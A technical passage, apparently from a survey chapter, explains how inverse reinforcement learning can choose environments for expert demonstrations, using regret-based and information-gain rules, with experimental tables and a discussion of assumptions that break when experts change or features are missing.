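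Real experimenters can choose from only a limited set of environments. For this case, Amin and Singh choose the environment that rules out the most candidate rewards in the worst case. They tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with movable walls, where one square was worth 10 points and five were worth 1. When the walls stayed fixed, the largest error averaged more than 5 points even for the best of 1,300 set-ups.

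Ruling out as many rewards as possible can waste demonstrations on differences that never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for the environment in which uncertainty about the reward would cost the most:

$$\max_T\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb E_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

For each possible dynamics T, the learner finds the policy π that loses the least on average over the rewards R it has not ruled out. It then requests a demonstration under dynamics where even this policy loses a lot. Suppose the learner at the junction gives equal probability to "10 for visiting X" and "9 for turning left". In the original layout, turning left is best under both rewards, so the loss is 0. In the swapped layout, even the best policy loses 4.5 points per round trip on average, so the learner requests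 a demonstration there.

In a maze task with three goals and several strips of lava, this method located all of them from two demonstrations in each of three mazes. Demonstrations in a fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. The version for larger problems uses adversarial IRL, which gives a single reward instead of a range of possible ones, so it estimates the uncertainty by comparing rewards inferred separately from each environment.

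Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this version on simulated control problems, giving every method 50 demonstrations. The table shows performance in new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Source of demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
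| IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying actions, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments improved the results for Hopper and HalfCheetah, but choosing them carefully gave no further improvement. Choosing carefully did help in the maze and for Swimmer. But simple copying outperformed every reward for Swimmer, presumably because the same movements kept working when the body and gravity changed. Choosing the environments is also slow, because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

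### Choosing by information gain

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also co-written by Villin and Dimitrakakis, describes a rule that needs less computation and proves how quickly it reduces the loss. The rule assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment P, a matrix H_P measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to small changes in the weights. The behaviour does not respond to changes that amount to potential shaping or that only affect rewards in places the expert cannot reach.

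The learner begins with a warm-up, in which it requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn. After that, it always picks the environment with the largest information gain:

$$g(P)=\big\lVert H^{-1/2}\,H_P\,H^{-1/2}\big\rVert$$

where H is the sum of the matrices for all the demonstrations so far. Suppose environment A would add 2 units of information about a weight for which the learner already has 100 units, and environment B would add 0.5 units about a weight for which it has 1. The gains are 0.02 and 0.5, so the learner picks B.

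The same ratio limits the loss from using the inferred reward in P. The error in a weight is likely to be large if H contains little information about that weight, and the error matters in P if behaviour there depends strongly on the weight. The worst loss across the available environments falls in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up.

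For an environment outside the available set, the limit has an extra term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It covers parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, such as the value of waiting at X if the robot has never been able to wait there.

In a test with 100 random mazes of 49 squares, the rule performed as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. But this version skipped the warm-up that the proof requires. With a warm-up that used a third of the budget, the method caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so a user cannot calculate it in advance.

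Another test used sets of ten random environments and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new ones. When the ten differed from one another to a similar degree, the loss (multiplied by 100) was 18.2 for a learner that used only one of them, 3.2 for one that took them in turn and 2.9 for one that used the information rule without warm-up. When some environments were much more unusual than others, the losses were 24.4, 19.6 and 12.6 respectively, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' method had a loss of 16.5. Choosing environments carefully therefore helps most when informative ones are rare.

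### What has to stay the same

All these experiments used simulated experts who followed the assumed model of behaviour. The information rule relied on that model when it chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, as it often did. A maximum entropy expert wanders at random in such a maze, and the learner concludes that all the reachable squares are equally good. A real person might instead stop, or search the wall for a gap. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a demonstration in an unsolvable maze wasted.

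The methods also assume that, in every environment, the expert wants the same thing, chooses with the same consistency and knows the dynamics. The table shows what happens at the junction when these assumptions fail. Before the swap, each operator values X one point more than Y and turns left 71% of the time.

| Operator after the swap | Turns left | Inferred reward for turning left | Inferred advantage of X |
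|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wants X and chooses as before | 29% | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses half as consistently | 39% | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| No longer prefers X | 50% | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Has not noticed the swap | 71% | 0.9 | 0 |

Every inferred reward in the table fits both layouts perfectly, but only the one in the top row is right. The operator who has not noticed the swap still wants X, but the learner concludes that the operator likes turning left and does not care about X. This mistake is more likely when a learner keeps changing the environment, because the expert has less time to get used to each version.

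If the operator's rationality were unknown but constant, it would only change the scale of the inferred reward here, and Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that Bayesian IRL can estimate it along with the reward. A single estimate for all environments would not fix the second row, where the operator's consistency changes. The proof for the information rule assumes that the level of consistency is known. If the assumed level is wrong, the bound on the loss gains a term proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour.

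The two demonstrations may also come from different people, each seen in one layout. A difference in their preferences would then look like an effect of the dynamics. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert while the environment changes over time, as it does in finance. This avoids comparing different people but requires the expert's goals to stay fixed. The study of the Lake Como dam operator instead assumed that changes in behaviour came from changes in goals.

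Known features are another strong requirement. The tests of the information rule gave every combination of state and action its own weight, so no feature could be missing. This is practical only in small environments. If the features leave out something the operator cares about, like the dog on the lawn, demonstrations in more environments may only make the estimate of a misleading reward more precise.

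Some violated assumptions can be detected from the experts' policies. With 18 states and 5 actions, two experts' policies give 90 equations, of which at most 35 are needed to determine the reward up to a constant. The remaining 55 or more hold only if a single reward can explain both policies. If any of them fails, some assumption is wrong, but the failure doesn't identify which one.

The choices at the junction provide no such check, because for any pair of percentages there is a reward that fits. A third layout in which both turns lead to X would test the inferred reward. For the operator who lost interest in X, the inferred reward predicts 61% left turns there, but this operator would turn left half the time. An operator who still had not noticed any change would turn left 71% of the time, as the wrong reward predicts, so the experimenter would have to show that operator a map before the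 test.
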